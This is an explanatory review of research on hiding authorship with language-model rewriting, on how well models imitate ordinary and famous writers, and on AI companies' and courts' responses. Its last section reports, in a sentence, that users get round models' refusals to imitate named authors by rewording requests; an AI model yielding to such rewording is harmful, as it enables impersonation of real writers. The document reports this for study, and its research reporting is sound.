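Language models rewrite text much more heavily, and the one recent test of this kind suggests that more of the protection lasts. In *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), a small language model read five texts by a person, described the person's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation, and then rewrote the person's texts to suppress those habits. On Google reviews by nine people, this lowered the F1 score of attribution software from 77% to 21%, compared with 29% for plain paraphrasing. When the attacker retrained the software on rewritten reviews,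 the score rose to 35%, recovering about a quarter of the drop.

That is still three times the rate expected from guessing among nine people. The style profile also contributed little, since simply telling the model to write neutrally lowered the score to 23%. Some of the protection may come from lost content. For example, a blogger's "interesting article on human stupidity" became "an intriguing piece about human behavior patterns", which hides the blogger's bluntness but also changes the meaning. Khan and colleagues accept that attribution scores can't be used to distinguish hidden style from lost content.

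Rewriting can even make a writer easier to identify. *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026) tested StyleRemix, a tool that adjusts chosen elements of style, on emails by seven employees of the energy company Enron. A classifier based on word counts scored 0.825 on the raw emails and 0.970 after the adaptive version of StyleRemix had rewritten them. A neural classifier's score rose from 0.691 to 0.845. This is possibly because the tool picks its adjustments separately for each writer. If all of one employee's emails shift in the same direction, a classifier could use that shift to identify the employee.

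A group at Columbia University tried to avoid individual signatures while keeping the style of a group, which is close to what a style-without-identity rule asks for. Researchers who build teaching tools need student forum posts that sound like students, but privacy rules often stop universities from releasing them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, describe a system that handles each post in four steps:

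1. One model reduces the post to bullet points, and another turns it into a template with the academic content blanked out.
2. The system finds 20 posts in a similar style and splits them into five sets, so that no student's posts appear in more than one set.
3. A language model writes one new version of the post for each set, using the set as a guide to style.
4. The system averages the style embeddings of the five versions, adds some random noise, and releases the version closest to the result.

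A student with an unusual way of writing can therefore influence only one of the five versions, and the averaging makes it unlikely that an odd version is chosen. The output kept the students' casual register, whereas a rival method based on plain paraphrasing made a post more formal. Attribution software identified the authors less often from the output than from the original posts. Li and colleagues claim no formal privacy guarantee. The template is an obvious place for a leak because it comes from the student's own post and keeps its connecting words and the order of its argument, which can be as habitual as punctuation.

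### Linking many posts by one person

Most obfuscation tools treat each text separately, but people post many times under one name, and weak clues to the writer's identity add up across posts, as they do across recordings. If an attacker averages many posts, chance differences such as mood tend to cancel out, but any trace of the writer that rewriting leaves in every post remains. A tool that hides the writer well enough in each post can therefore fail to hide them across the whole account. People also return to the same problems and opinions, and a faithful rewrite has to keep these clues.

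Ma and colleagues designed their system, AAST, for this problem. A model first summarises each post, which strips out much of the wording, and another model writes four new versions from the summary. The system discards the two versions closest in style to the original. It then compares bundles of posts, choosing the version that minimises

score = 0.6 · (similarity to the person's other bundle) − 0.4 · (similarity to the nearest bundles by other people)

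Suppose one version would make the bundle 0.80 similar to the person's other posts and 0.70 similar to its nearest neighbours. Its score is (0.6 × 0.80) − (0.4 × 0.70) = 0.20. Another version, with similarities of 0.72 and 0.75, scores 0.13, and the system prefers it because its score is lower. A tool that judged each post alone would have no reason to prefer it.

The AAST evaluation used Reddit posts about financial hardship written by 250 people. Given one bundle of a person's rewritten posts, the attacker used LUAR, a widely used authorship embedding, to rank all 250 people by how closely their other rewritten bundle resembled it. The table shows how often (%) the right person ranked in the top eight, where guessing would give 3.2%.

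| Posts in each bundle | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 45.6 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| KiP | 17.6 | 63.6 | 86.4 | 97.8 |
| JAMDEC | 8.4 | 27.2 | 41.6 | 74.8 |
| AAST (Phi-4 version) | 3.6 | 11.8 | 31.8 | 60.7 |

An attacker who has one post rewritten with AAST does no better than guessing at its author. With sixteen posts, the attacker's top eight candidates include the real author more than half the time, so AAST slows the growth of the risk as posts accumulate but doesn't stop it.

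AAST itself uses LUAR to choose versions, so the test favours AAST. An independent attacker that counts short sequences of letters and words did worse than LUAR with sixteen posts per bundle. It ranked the right person in the top eight for 22% of AAST's bundles, 40% of JAMDEC's and 64% of KiP's. Neither attacker had trained on rewritten text. In another test, a simple classifier was trained on half of the users to tell whether two bundles, apparently rewritten ones, had the same author. On the other half, with sixteen posts per bundle, its AUC was between 72% and 76% for AAST's two versions, 84% for KiP and 90% for JAMDEC, compared with 96% for the original posts. Ma and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work.

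AAST also assumes that the person rewrites the whole account. An attacker who has unaltered writing by the same person poses a different threat. The AAST paper tested this by comparing journalists' rewritten tweets with their real news articles, and their rewritten articles with their real tweets. Among 500 journalists, the right one was in the top eight 5% to 8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. Much of that protection may come from the change of genre, which weakens attribution even without rewriting.

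The second term in AAST's formula moves a person's posts towards those of the most similar other people, and Ma and colleagues warn that this could lead an attacker to attribute the posts to one of them instead.

### Imitating people who are not famous

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie on a trip around the world and emailed her family in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists found that his served a different grammatical function from hers.

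If a style is distinctive enough, people can imitate it, at least well enough to mislead older attribution software. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes an experiment in which online workers read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* and then described their own day in his style. Two kinds of attribution software identified McCarthy as the author of half of these descriptions.

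Language models have had more trouble imitating ordinary writers. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* gave GPT-4o samples of people's emails, text messages and tweets and asked it to rewrite other texts in their style. None of the four kinds of prompt, which ranged from a single sentence to detailed instructions, got the rewrites past established verification software. Some of the software rejected the imitations more reliably than it rejected real texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied.

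Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well six models could imitate more than 400 writers, giving the models five writing samples for each text. The imitations were closer in news articles and emails than in blogs and forum posts, where the models reverted to a generic tone. More samples helped only a little.

Newer models did not do much better. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. They gave six models three reviews by each reviewer and asked for a review of a different kind of product in the same style. An imitation succeeded if LUAR placed it as close to the person's real reviews as it usually places two reviews by one author. Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2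 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

Gemini had mostly copied from the samples. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that matched the samples exactly, whereas different reviews by the same people shared only 58. A prompt that forbade copying reduced the number only to 690. In one case Gemini reused a complaint about Fitbit and replaced the company's name with "the developers". The software accepted these texts as the reviewers' because much of the wording was theirs.

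Prompting is the easiest kind of attack, and the results don't rule out that a more determined attacker could succeed. Gupta and Ishihara cite 2025 work by Alperin and colleagues, in which attacks with open models got up to 78% of impersonations past verification software. They also cite studies in which human readers failed to notice that a model had imitated an individual author. Gupta and Ishihara tested models from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

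*Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) found that giving a model background information about the writer improved its imitations, especially of speeches, but generally made it worse at hiding the writer's identity.

### Imitating published authors

A famous author's books give an imitator far more material than three reviews do. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 prize-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. Both received the same description of the author's style, the same 20 sample passages and the same outline of what should happen.

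Readers then saw one human and one AI imitation next to a passage by the real author and chose the imitation closer to the author's style, without knowing which was AI. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 other people with college degrees. The odds in the paper imply that when the models worked from the prompt alone, the writers chose the AI version about 29% of the time and the other readers about half the time.

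The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the events in each one, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. They excluded from training the passages that the imitations would be based on. After this training, the expert readers chose the AI version 74% of the time and the general readers 80%. The fine-tuned models beat the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors, regardless of how much an author had published. The median cost was $81 per author.

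The models had not simply memorised the books. The overlap in wording between the generated passages and the originals was between 0.16 and 0.23, where 1 would mean complete overlap. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which describes the same kind of fine-tuning, reports the same range. This is the opposite of Gemini's result with the Amazon reviewers, and a better example of imitating a style without copying sentences.

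The experiment doesn't show that readers would take the passages for the authors' own work. Readers chose the closer of two imitations, so the winner might still not fool anyone who knew the author's writing well. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned passages therefore look human to a detector, but attribution software might not attribute them to Atwood. To test the rule, researchers would need to mix the imitations with unpublished passages by the real authors and ask regular readers which are genuine.

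A convincing imitation also isn't necessarily an impersonation. If the shop owner's newsletter sounds exactly like the columnist but carries the shop's name, subscribers still know who sent it. The same paragraphs in an email signed with the columnist's name would deceive them. In text, much of the difference lies in the attached name, which a model can't control once the user has copied the words.

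### What AI companies allow

Chakrabarty and colleagues say that some developers have their models refuse requests for text "in the style of" a named author, but that users can get round this by rewording the request. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each produced 50 imitations for their study, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted training examples that asked for the "style and voice" of a named living author. Gupta and Ishihara had to drop Perplexity from their test because it kept refusing to imitate the Amazon reviewers, while the six models they kept all complied.

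A filter on names, like the one Suno applies to musicians, would not have stopped most of this, because a user can paste in 20 sample passages without saying who wrote them. A company could instead check the output with an authorship embedding and block text that is too similar to a known writer's work. This would have caught some of Gemini's copied reviews, but it might also block authors who want help with their own next chapter.

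US copyright law protects an author's words but not their style. The legal dispute is therefore mostly about whether copying books to train a model counts as fair use, an exception that depends partly on harm to the market for the originals. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by 13 authors, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted that a large number of competing AI books could count as such harm. He expected famous authors with loyal readers to lose little. Chakrabarty and colleagues think their results suggest otherwise, because readers preferred imitations of such authors. They argue that fine-tuning a model on one author's books to imitate that author should not be fair use.

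For general-purpose models, they suggest either blocking imitations of individual authors, except parodies, or requiring a prominent label on AI-written text. A label would do more against impersonation than against competition. Readers who see the label won't think that Atwood wrote the book, but some may still buy the book because it is cheaper.
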